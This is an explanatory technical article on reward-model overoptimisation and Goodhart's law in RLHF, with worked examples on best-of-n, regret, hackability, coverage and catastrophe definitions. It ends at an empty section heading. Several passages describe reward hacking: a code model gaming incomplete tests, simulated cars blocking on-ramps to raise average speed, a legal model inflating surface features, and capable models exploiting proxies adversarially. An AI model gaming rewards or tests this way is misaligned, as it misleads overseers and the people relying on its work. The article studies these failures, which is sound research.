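# Optimising an approximate utility in place of an unknown true reward

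## The unknown true reward and the proxy that replaces it

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward that rates the result, and is adjusted to earn higher rewards. In games the reward is easy to state because the rules determine who has won. For many tasks that people now give to AI systems, such as answering questions in conversation, nobody can state the true reward, the unknown function that measures how good each outcome is by the designer's or user's preferences. Developers instead optimise a proxy, an approximate measure of quality that they learn from data or write by hand. Optimising the proxy usually brings real improvement at first, but beyond some point the true reward can fall while the proxy keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

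Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. Economics has a related adage, Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies the law, in this wording, to machine learning.

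### Policy, true reward and proxy

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that switches the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F, so its probabilities are all 0 or 1. A language model is a policy with far more actions. The situation is a prompt x, the action is a complete response y, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. A game-playing program makes a long chain of moves, but in the usual set-up for language models, each episode has only one prompt, one response and one score.

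The true reward of response y to prompt x is r(x, y), and its proxy score is r̂(x, y). A policy's true reward is the average of r over its responses, weighted by their probabilities. Developers want this average to be high, but during training they can compute only the average of r̂.

The true reward is unavailable because nobody can write it down, and because it is impractical to ask a person for its value every time training needs one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, illustrate the first problem with a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear which function. They warn that a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that maximises the approximation without satisfying the people who wrote it. The same problem arises with language. Bista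 (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a helpful answer should be accurate and relevant, brief in some contexts and detailed in others, and honest about what is uncertain, and that a fixed rule cannot easily encode all that.

A single true reward function r may not exist at all. Lambert collects several reasons for doubt: people's preferences change over time, they depend on how a screen displays the options, they can be circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), and results in social choice theory show that no method of combining many people's preferences meets every reasonable standard of fairness. "The true reward" is therefore an idealisation, but a useful one, because the proxy can only be wrong relative to some fixed standard. Even a proxy that matched r perfectly would leave open whose preferences r represents.

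Asking people directly would avoid the need for a formula, but the systems that Christiano and colleagues trained needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch and rate. They instead fitted a model to a small number of human judgements and used it as a proxy to supply the reward the rest of the time. People compared video clips of one to two seconds, taking three to five seconds per comparison. The experiments with human raters took between 30 minutes and five hours of the raters' time and covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Lambert estimates that, even at this reduced rate, collecting judgements well for a modern language model costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions.

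A programmer may write the proxy reward by hand or base it on automatic tests instead of human judgements. A model that writes code, for instance, can be rewarded according to the share of tests its program passes. This score is objective and easy to compute, but it is still a proxy, and Bista notes that a model can game it if the tests are incomplete. Current training methods often combine both kinds of proxy. In a late stage of training DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, the reward came from checkable answers on reasoning problems and from learned reward models on other tasks.

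### From human choices to a reward model

The standard way to build a learned proxy for a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT. ChatGPT's training largely followed the same method.

Fine-tuning begins with a model that has learned only to continue text from the internet. Asked "What is the capital of France?", it may well reply with more questions about capitals. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model on some 13,000 prompts paired with such answers. The result is the starting policy, the model before any optimisation against a proxy. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of it as a reference policy, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026)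 sets out, so that they can measure how far the trained model later moves from it.

Next the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and people choose between them, which is easier than scoring each one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a rater who has no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but is confident about which of two answers is safer or more accurate. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to rank between four and nine responses at a time, for 33,000 prompts. Each ranking contains between six pairs (for four responses) and 36 (for nine).

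To turn choices into scores one needs an assumption about how choices depend on rewards. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two responses to the same prompt, it sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If y₁ has a reward of 1 and y₂ a reward of 0, the gap is 1 and people choose y₁ with probability 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731, or about 73 times in 100. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

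The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to maximise the probability that the formula, with r̂ in place of r, gives to the recorded choices. For each pair, the loss is −ln σ(r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected)). If the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the pair changes the model's parameters more.

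The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves each predicted choice unchanged. Zhao proves more generally that choices determine rewards only up to a constant, which may differ between prompts. A raw score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. OpenAI's team shifted all scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero, but that zero point is only a convention. Errors in the differences harm optimisation, but the unknown constant does not, because it never changes which response to a prompt is best.

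The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of labellers who had contributed to their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Two labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a person's choice about as well as another person's choice would have. But these figures cover only the responses that people compared, most of which came from models whose only fine-tuning was supervised. They give little information about responses that such models almost never write.

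In the last step, the policy answers a new set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), and the reward model scores each answer in place of people. Training then raises the probability of high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

### Two ways to optimise against a proxy

The simplest way to use a proxy is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application to language models, calls the procedure "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training". It requires more computation at the time of use, however, because every answer takes n generations. Setting n = 1 gives the starting policy, and increasing n optimises more strongly for the proxy.

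Best-of-n returns a response that scores no higher than y on the proxy only if all n draws score no higher than y. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that, when no two responses tie, best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

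Policy-gradient training changes the model itself. The model produces a response y, the proxy scores it, and the update moves the model's parameters in proportion to

(r̂(x, y) − b) ∇ ln π(y|x).

The gradient ∇ ln π(y|x) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make y more likely, and b is a baseline, typically an average score. Responses that score above the baseline become more probable, and those that score below it become less probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method that keeps each update small. These small updates still add up, because each one starts from the model produced by the previous update, whereas best-of-n always selects among samples from the starting policy.

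To say how far either method has moved a policy, researchers use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π₀ is the reference policy and the sum runs over all responses y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the starting policy gives a good and a bad response with probability 1/2 each, and one applies best-of-2. The bad response survives only if both draws are bad, so its probability falls to 1/4 and that of the good one rises to 3/4. The good response has become 1.5 times as likely, and ln 1.5 = 0.405. The bad one has become half as likely, and ln 0.5 = −0.693. The divergence is 0.75 × 0.405 − 0.25 × 0.693 = 0.131 nats. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero, and a policy that sometimes gives a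 response to which the reference policy assigns probability zero has an infinite one.

Many papers compute the divergence of best-of-n with the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, but Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. With two equally likely responses and n = 2, the formula gives 0.193 nats, while the true divergence is 0.131. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence in this example never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The formula is accurate when the n draws are almost certain to be all different, as they tend to be with long texts, so the published figures for language models are probably not far off.

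### An example with three responses

In a hypothetical example, a model can give only three responses to a medical question. Response A is vague and useless. Response B is correct and careful. Response C is long, confident and dangerously wrong, but written in a way that a reward model scores highly.

| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
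| B | 0.099 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.001 | −4 | 4 |

The starting policy's average true reward is 0.9 × 0 + 0.099 × 1 + 0.001 × (−4) = 0.095, and its average proxy score is 0.103. Anyone comparing these averages would conclude that the proxy was excellent.

A check against human choices would be just as reassuring. If two responses are drawn from the starting policy, neither is C in 99.8% of cases, and in those cases the proxy predicts people's choices exactly as well as the true reward would. The Bradley–Terry formula puts the chance that people choose C over B below 1% with the true rewards, but at 95% with the proxy scores. Labellers would hardly ever get the chance to correct this error. Even if they ranked nine responses to this question, the most that InstructGPT's labellers saw at once, the chance that C would be among them is below 1%. The reward model extrapolated C's score of 4 from other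 text.

Optimisation changes how often C appears. Best-of-4 gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.656, 0.340 and 0.004, which makes B more than three times as likely as before and C about four times as likely. In policy-gradient training, C has no effect until the model samples it. Its proxy score is 3.9 points above the average, while B's is only 0.9 above, so a single sample of C has more than four times the weight of a single sample of B in the update.

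The best policy under the true reward always gives B. It has a true reward of 1 and lies 2.3 nats from the starting policy. The best policy under the proxy always gives C and lies 6.9 nats from the starting policy. It has a proxy score of 4 but a true reward of −4. Its regret, the shortfall in true reward against the policy that always gives B, is therefore 5.

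## How the error of a proxy and the loss it causes are measured

In the medical example, the proxy agreed with the true reward on 999 of every 1,000 responses that the starting policy gave, but the policy that maximised the proxy fell 5 points short of the best policy. Whether such a proxy counts as accurate depends on the measure of error. The common measures differ in which responses they include, and none of them alone determines the loss, which also depends on which responses the optimised policy gives. In the formulas below, J(π) is the true reward of a policy π and Ĵ(π) is its average proxy score.

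### Average error and uniform error

The simplest measure is the average error on the starting policy's outputs,

Σ π₀(y|x) |r̂(x, y) − r(x, y)|,

averaged over prompts. The proxy's zero point is arbitrary, so one first has to shift it to match that of the true reward. In the medical example the proxy is wrong only about C, by 8 points, and C has a probability of 0.001, so the average error is 0.008. Reward-model training tends to keep this kind of error small, because people mostly compare such outputs.

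But the average error uses the starting policy's probabilities, and optimisation changes them. For the policy that always gives C, the same proxy has an average error of 8, a thousand times as much. If the starting policy never gave C, the proxy's score for C could be a million without adding anything to the average error.

A uniform error bound requires |r̂ − r| ≤ ε for every response to every prompt, however unlikely. Every policy's average proxy score is then within ε of its average true reward, and the policy that maximises the proxy can be at most 2ε worse than the best one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that in many realistic cases the proxy is off by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations, so no useful bound of this kind holds. The bound is not useful in the medical example either. Subtracting 4 from every proxy score gives the smallest possible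 ε, which is 4. This guarantees a loss of at most 8, but no policy in the example can lose more than 5.

### Ranking every policy correctly

Perhaps the scores need not be right, so long as they put policies in the right order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable on a given set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

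J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′).

If the set contains no such pair, the proxy and the true reward are unhackable, and no change of policy that raises the proxy score can lower the true reward. An unhackable proxy can still give the same score to two policies that differ in true reward, so it seems that a proxy could be simpler than the true reward and still safe to optimise.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner.

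Even the better of these proxies ranks some behaviours in the wrong order once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 point to the owner and scores 1 on the proxy. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten is worth 1.9 points to the owner but scores only 0.9 on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose a set of policies contains an open set, meaning roughly that it includes some policy and every policy sufficiently similar to it. If the true reward is not the same for all policies in the set, an unhackable proxy must either give them all the same score, which makes it useless, or rank them exactly as the true reward does. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, states that are all reachable, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It assumes nothing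 else about how the environment responds to actions. The theorem still applies if bad policies are excluded by keeping only those within a fixed margin of the optimum.

The argument is easiest for policies that can toss a coin at the start of a run and remember the result. If the proxy is unhackable, some policy is best on both true reward and proxy score, and some policy is worst on both. A mixture follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise, so its value on both measures rises steadily with λ. If another policy matched the mixture with λ = 0.3 in true reward but the mixture with λ = 0.6 in proxy score, the mixture with λ = 0.45 would have a higher true reward than that policy and a lower proxy score, which would make the proxy hackable. Every policy must therefore match the same mixture on both measures, so the two rankings are identical. Skalse and colleagues need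 a longer proof for policies that cannot remember a coin toss. It uses the fact that a policy's true reward is a sum of the rewards of all state–action pairs, each weighted by how often the policy visits that state and takes that action there. These weights are called the policy's occupancy measure.

They show that for any finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing exception for the rare case in which the occupancy measures of all the policies lie on a single line. It also rederives the main theorem as a special case of a result that covers errors in a system's model of its environment.

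A language model normally chooses its words at random, so the result for finite sets is not very reassuring. The main theorem may not cover a particular language model either, because the number of possible responses vastly exceeds the number of parameters, and the policies that one network can represent need not contain the open set that the theorem requires. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite sets without open subsets, and a non-trivial unhackable proxy exists for only one of them.

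A more serious limitation is that hackability does not measure how much true reward is lost or which policy optimisation leads to. If the proxy in the medical example scored C at −3.9 instead of its true reward of −4, and were otherwise correct, it would still be hackable. A policy that gives B with probability 0.798 and C otherwise has a true reward of −0.01 and a proxy score of 0.01, while the policy that always gives A has 0 on both. But maximising this proxy would lead to the best policy, which always gives B.

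Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it also counts policies with a high true reward and a low proxy score, which optimisation would hardly ever find. Their example is a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deploying it.

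### Correlation under the starting policy

Laidlaw and colleagues look for a definition that fits the proxies people actually choose and excludes functions that were never sensible proxies. For example, optimising the negative of the true reward would lower the true reward, but nobody would say that a good proxy had failed. They also want a threshold that separates harmful results from mediocre ones. They use a base policy for both purposes. In language model training, this is the starting policy.

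A proxy is a correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy encounters:

ρ = E[(r̂ − Ĵ(π₀)) (r − J(π₀))] / (σ̂ σ) > 0,

where σ̂ and σ are the standard deviations of the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. The proxy is hackable, in a different sense from that of Skalse and colleagues, if a policy that maximises it has less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition as the less strict of the two, and proves that proxies repaired by its method meet the standard.

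In one traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving the two rise together, since traffic moves faster when roads are clear. But when the autonomous cars maximise average speed, they block the on-ramps to keep highway traffic flowing freely. The cars on the ramps wait indefinitely, and the true reward falls far below its level under human driving.

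In the medical example, the covariance of proxy and true reward under the starting policy is 0.073, and their standard deviations are 0.323 and 0.326, which gives a correlation of about 0.70. Without C, the correlation would be exactly 1. Correlation is much more sensitive to a rare large error than the average error is, because it depends on squares and products of deviations. But 0.70 is still fairly high, and the proxy is hackable because always giving C has a true reward of −4, compared with 0.095 for the starting policy.

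A high correlation between proxy and true reward, when computed across several prompts, does not guarantee that optimising the proxy will raise the true reward. Suppose the two possible answers to an easy question have true rewards of 10 and 11, the two answers to a hard question have true rewards of 0 and 1, and the starting policy gives all four equally often. A proxy that swaps the two scores within each question has a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward, because it still separates the easy question from the hard one. But the policy that maximises this proxy always picks the worse answer, which lowers the average true reward from 5.5 to 5. Optimisation depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, so a correlation computed within prompts is more informative for language models.

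Laidlaw and colleagues also use their definition to derive a training penalty, which comes with a limit on the harm. This limit depends on both the correlation and how far the policy has moved; the correlation alone is not enough to set one.

### Regret and its sources

Theorists measure the loss caused by a proxy as regret, which is the true reward of the best policy in a stated comparison class minus that of the policy obtained. The class may contain all policies or only those within a certain KL divergence of the starting policy, and the same policy can have a large regret against the first class and none against the second.

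Let π* be the best policy in the class and π̂ the policy that training produces. Adding and subtracting their proxy scores splits the regret into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The expression in the first bracket is the proxy's underestimate of the best policy, and that in the last is its overestimate of the policy obtained. The middle bracket compares the two policies' proxy scores. If π̂ has the highest proxy score in the class, the middle bracket cannot be positive, and so

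regret ≤ underestimate of the best policy + overestimate of the policy obtained.

Adding a constant to the proxy lowers the underestimate and raises the overestimate by the same amount, so the bound does not depend on the proxy's arbitrary zero point. Under a uniform error bound of ε, each is at most ε, which gives the 2ε above.

For the policy that always gives C, the three parts are 0, −3 and 8, and they add up to the regret of 5. The same calculation works at every stage of best-of-n:

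| Draws n | Proxy score | True reward | Overestimate | Regret against all policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.103 | 0.095 | 0.008 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 0.356 | 0.324 | 0.032 | 0.676 |
| 29 | 1.039 | 0.810 | 0.229 | 0.190 |
| 200 | 1.544 | 0.093 | 1.451 | 0.907 |
| Limit as n grows | 4 | −4 | 8 | 5 |

The underestimate of the best policy is 0 in every row, because the best policy always gives B and the proxy scores B correctly. The overestimate grows from 0.008 to 8, although the proxy never changes. The gain from finding B more often outweighs the overestimate up to 29 draws, but after that the overestimate outweighs the gain.

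*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), which studies learning from a fixed dataset, derives a version of this split for tasks with many steps and explains the asymmetry. The true reward alone determines the best policy, so errors that average out to zero for each action also average out to zero for that policy, however much search is done. The chosen policy does depend on the errors, because search favours actions with high proxy scores, and a score can be high because it is an overestimate.

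Suppose one action has a true value of 1, and developers have measured it 100 times, so their estimate is nearly exact. All other actions are worth 0, and developers have measured each of them once, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. If they choose the action with the highest estimate, they choose wrongly in about 16% of cases with one alternative, about 82% with ten, and almost always with a hundred. Adding alternatives does not make the individual estimates less accurate on average, but it tends to raise the highest estimate among the alternatives.

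### Coverage

The maximum size of the overestimate depends on coverage, which is how well the data used to build the proxy represent a given policy's outputs. The same dataset can cover one policy well and another hardly at all.

Coverage limits a policy's average error, which is at most the starting policy's average error multiplied by the largest factor by which the policy has made any response likelier. In the medical example, always giving B makes B about 10 times as likely, so the average error can rise from 0.008 to at most about 0.08. Always giving C makes C 1,000 times as likely, which raises the bound to 8, the actual error. The starting policy's outputs are therefore enough to show that the proxy is nearly right about B, but not how wrong it is about C.

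Counting responses one by one is too pessimistic, however, because a reward model generalises from one response to others. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats the true reward as a weighted sum of known features of the response, such as the numbers in a language model's last layer. People's choices then reveal information about the weights. Coverage depends on whether the compared responses differed in the features that matter for a given policy, so a response that no one has compared with another can still be well covered.

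Zhu and colleagues use this model to show that maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a reward model to recorded choices, can fail. Their counterexample has four actions and two features with true weights of −1 and 0.1, plus another feature that is always zero.

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

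Out of n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining one, between a₂ and a₃, is the only evidence about the first feature. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the worse action a₂ in this comparison with probability 0.27. If they do, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight, and the policy that maximises the fitted reward will usually choose a₁ or a₂, either of which loses at least 1 point. The expected regret stays above 0.1 however often people compare a₁ with a₂.

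A pessimistic method succeeds on the same data. It rates each policy by the lowest reward the policy gets under any weights reasonably compatible with the recorded choices. The first feature's weight is highly uncertain, so a₁ and a₂ get low ratings. The best action, a₄, appears in no comparison, but its features are the difference between those of a₁ and a₂, which people compared n − 1 times. Its rating is therefore accurate, and the regret of the pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

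Suppose the proxy's error on each response is at most a known margin Γ. Subtracting Γ from the proxy score gives a corrected score that never overestimates any policy and underestimates the best policy by at most twice that policy's average margin. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* proves that regret is limited to this same amount. This pessimistic approach therefore needs data that cover the best policy, whereas plain maximisation needs data that cover every policy it might choose.

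The counterexample is somewhat artificial, because people compare a₂ with a₃ only once even when n is a million. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) acknowledge in *Iterative Data Smoothing* that if every pair kept a fixed share of the comparisons, maximum likelihood would recover the true reward as the data grew. But they argue that preference datasets have long tails, so some comparisons remain rare. In their simplest case, the first of three options is worth 1 and the others 0. People compare the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third once. The third option has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison, and if it wins, maximum likelihood places it infinitely far above the first. With ten such rarely tested options instead of one, the chance that at least one wins is 96%.

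*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) notes that practical datasets often fail to cover all features. Fitting to such a dataset cannot identify the true reward exactly, so the paper bounds the regret instead.

Pessimism is hard to apply in practice because someone has to know the margin. A reward model that is confidently wrong about C would need a margin of at least 8 there, and the data cannot be used to find this number. Zhu and colleagues (2023) concede that their algorithm may not be directly implementable when the reward model is a neural network. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) notes that such pessimistic methods have strong guarantees but are "rarely applicable".

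### Regret, overoptimisation, reward hacking and catastrophe

The best-of-n table helps to show how these four terms differ. Regret compares a policy with the best one available, and every row has some. At 29 draws it is 0.19, although the policy's true reward is more than eight times that of the starting policy. Overoptimisation begins after 29 draws, when the true reward starts to fall while the proxy score keeps rising, but the policy at 50 draws is still far better than the starting policy. Reward hacking, as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, begins at 200 draws, when the true reward drops below the starting policy's 0.095.

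None of the three shows whether anyone is worse off than without the system. Suppose a useless answer leaves the patient as well off as no answer, so having no model is worth 0. Best-of-n then becomes harmful only at 224 draws. Between 200 and 223 draws, the model does worse than the starting policy but still better than having no model.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that theoretical work on misaligned AI needs other ways to measure performance. Most of this work compares performance with the best case, but performance below the best case can still be beneficial. Some of it also uses the worst case, for instance by dividing regret by the gap between the best and worst cases. But the worst case is what a capable and malicious agent would achieve, and the usual worry is about an agent that causes great harm as a by-product of pursuing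 some other goal. Marklund et al. compare this to people cutting down a rainforest, which is a disaster for the animals there but arguably a much smaller one than if people had set out to torture them.

They propose two reference values. The baseline value, V∅, is the expected true reward over time if nobody deploys the agent. Performance below it is detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below it, however, so a definition of catastrophe needs a scale as well as a threshold. The orthogonal value, V⊥, provides one. It is the expected true reward of a course of events that has no connection with human preferences. Formally, this course of events is statistically independent of the true reward function and has the simplest probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1,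 if

V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V∅.

The condition holds for any performance no better than the baseline when η = 0, but only for performance at or below the orthogonal value when η = 1.

The orthogonal value is usually much lower than the baseline because the world already suits what people want better than a random state would. People have spent a long time improving it and would go on doing so without the agent. They have also evolved to suit it, for example by breathing the oxygen in the air. An agent that brings the world down to the orthogonal value undoes all these benefits.

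The baseline and orthogonal values can be calculated exactly in a toy world. Marklund and colleagues use a 48-by-48 grid with one desirable and one undesirable location, both placed at random. Past human activity has brought the state close to the desirable location, and without the agent it would keep moving closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable present state and 3.7 from expected improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, because an unrelated path is as likely to pass near the undesirable location as near the desirable one. An agent with an expected performance of 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic, because it loses half of the difference between the baseline and orthogonal values.

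They turn to the computer game Minecraft for an example of a catastrophe, since nobody would call an unlucky path across a grid one. A player may spend a very long time building a city out of blocks. If a random process filled every cell of the world with an arbitrary block, it would destroy the city, but the result would still be better than the worst case. For a designer with a phobia of spiders, the worst case might be a city of buildings shaped like giant spiders. A very short program could hardly describe a good city or a spider city, so they expect every sufficiently simple distribution to give a similar result.

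This part of the argument is informal and depends on the programming language, since one could construct a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description. The paper dismisses such languages as pathological but does not explain why simple states should be undesirable in ordinary ones. The definition also averages over the designer's uncertainty about the world and their own preferences, so it rates a design process before the outcome is known. A process that usually works well may therefore avoid the label even if it occasionally produces a disastrous agent.

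## Why optimising an imperfect proxy can lower the true reward

In the medical example, best-of-4 raised the true reward slightly less than it raised the proxy score. Beyond 29 draws, the true reward fell. Under selection, almost any error in a proxy makes the true reward rise less than the proxy score, but random error alone does not make the true reward fall.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional kind does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. The scheme is still helpful here because the four kinds differ in whether they can lower the true reward.

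### Selection on noise

The regressional kind comes from selecting on noise. Suppose an employer scores 100 equally good candidates, and each score contains a random error from a standard normal distribution. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5, so the winner's score is about 2.5 too high. The employer will be disappointed but has lost nothing, because every other candidate was just as good.

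Candidates usually differ in quality. Let X be the true reward of a randomly drawn response, Z the proxy's error on it, and P = X + Z the proxy score. Suppose X and Z are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and let k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)). The covariance of X − kP with P is

Var(X) − k (Var(X) + Var(Z)) = 0.

For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence. The average of X − kP is therefore zero whatever the value of P, and so

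E[X | P = p] = p × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the means are not zero, the same formula relates the deviations from the means. Gao and colleagues prove this and show that the formula holds approximately for any small, bounded error as long as the true reward is normal.

If true reward and error both have a variance of 1, the response with the highest proxy score out of 100 has an average proxy score of 3.5 and an average true reward of 1.8. With 10,000 responses, these averages rise to 5.4 and 2.7. If the error's standard deviation is three times that of the true reward, the top-scoring response out of 100 has an average proxy score of 7.9 and an average true reward of 0.8. About nine tenths of its score is error, but its average true reward is still higher than that of a random response, which is 0.

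This kind of noise can never make the expected true reward fall. The fraction k is never negative, and another draw can only raise the highest score, so the expected true reward rises, or stays flat if all responses are equally good. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true reward did eventually fall, so they conclude that their proxies must have had another kind of error.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects it. Here, multiplying each score by k gives an unbiased forecast of the true reward, but the same response still ranks first and is chosen.

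The result depends on the assumption that the error is unrelated to the true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the two have a covariance c. If one keeps only responses that score above a high threshold m, their average true reward is approximately

m × (Var(X) + c) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2c).

This is negative if c is below −Var(X), but then the proxy correlates negatively with the true reward, so optimising it never helps. With normal variables, the expected true reward is a linear function of the proxy score, so it cannot rise first and fall later.

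Errors that average zero can still lower the true reward if they tend to be larger for some options than for others. In the earlier example of one well-measured action worth 1 and many poorly measured actions worth 0, adding more of the poorly measured actions lowers the expected true reward from 1 towards 0. More optimisation can also become useless or harmful when very large errors are common enough, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*.

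### Extremal, causal and adversarial effects

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to outputs unlike those on which the relationship between proxy and goal was observed. For example, Gao and colleagues note that if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that length is good without limit.

Suppose the true reward of an answer of L hundred words is L − 0.1L², and people have only compared answers of up to 100 words. In that range the second term is at most 0.1, so a proxy score of L is nearly right. The true reward peaks at 2.5 for an answer of 500 words, returns to 0 at 1,000 words and falls to −20 at 2,000 words, where the proxy score is +20. OpenAI's team saw optimised models write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

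Response C in the medical example is also a case of extremal error. Gao and colleagues expect this kind of error to be the main cause of the falls they measured in language models. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal errors to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes extremal errors as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

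As optimisation increases, the expected true reward can change direction more than once, because a proxy can be wrong in several separate places. Suppose four responses, in order of rising proxy score, have true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and each is a hundred times rarer than the one before. The average true reward of best-of-n is then about 0.9 at 1,000 draws, 0.1 at 100,000 and 1 at ten million, so developers who see a decline can't be sure that the maximum is behind them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the expected true reward changes direction at most once, but this depends on how the true reward varies with the proxy score.

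The causal kind arises when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher who changes students' grades makes the grades useless as a measure of learning, but the students know as much as before. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. The features all shifted in the rewarded direction, and the proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7. The true reward stayed near zero, averaging 0.03 over the second half of training.

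Manipulating a proxy in this way leaves the true reward below what the proxy predicts, but doesn't lower it unless the manipulation itself does harm, for example because the teacher spends teaching time changing grades. Gao and colleagues likewise expect causal errors in reward models to behave much like regressional ones.

In the adversarial kind, another agent exploits the proxy for its own goals. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to kill for the money. India ended up with more cobras than before, so the true reward fell. Gao and colleagues did not expect their 2022 models to be capable of such strategies, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold for models that are.

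### Attributes left out of the proxy

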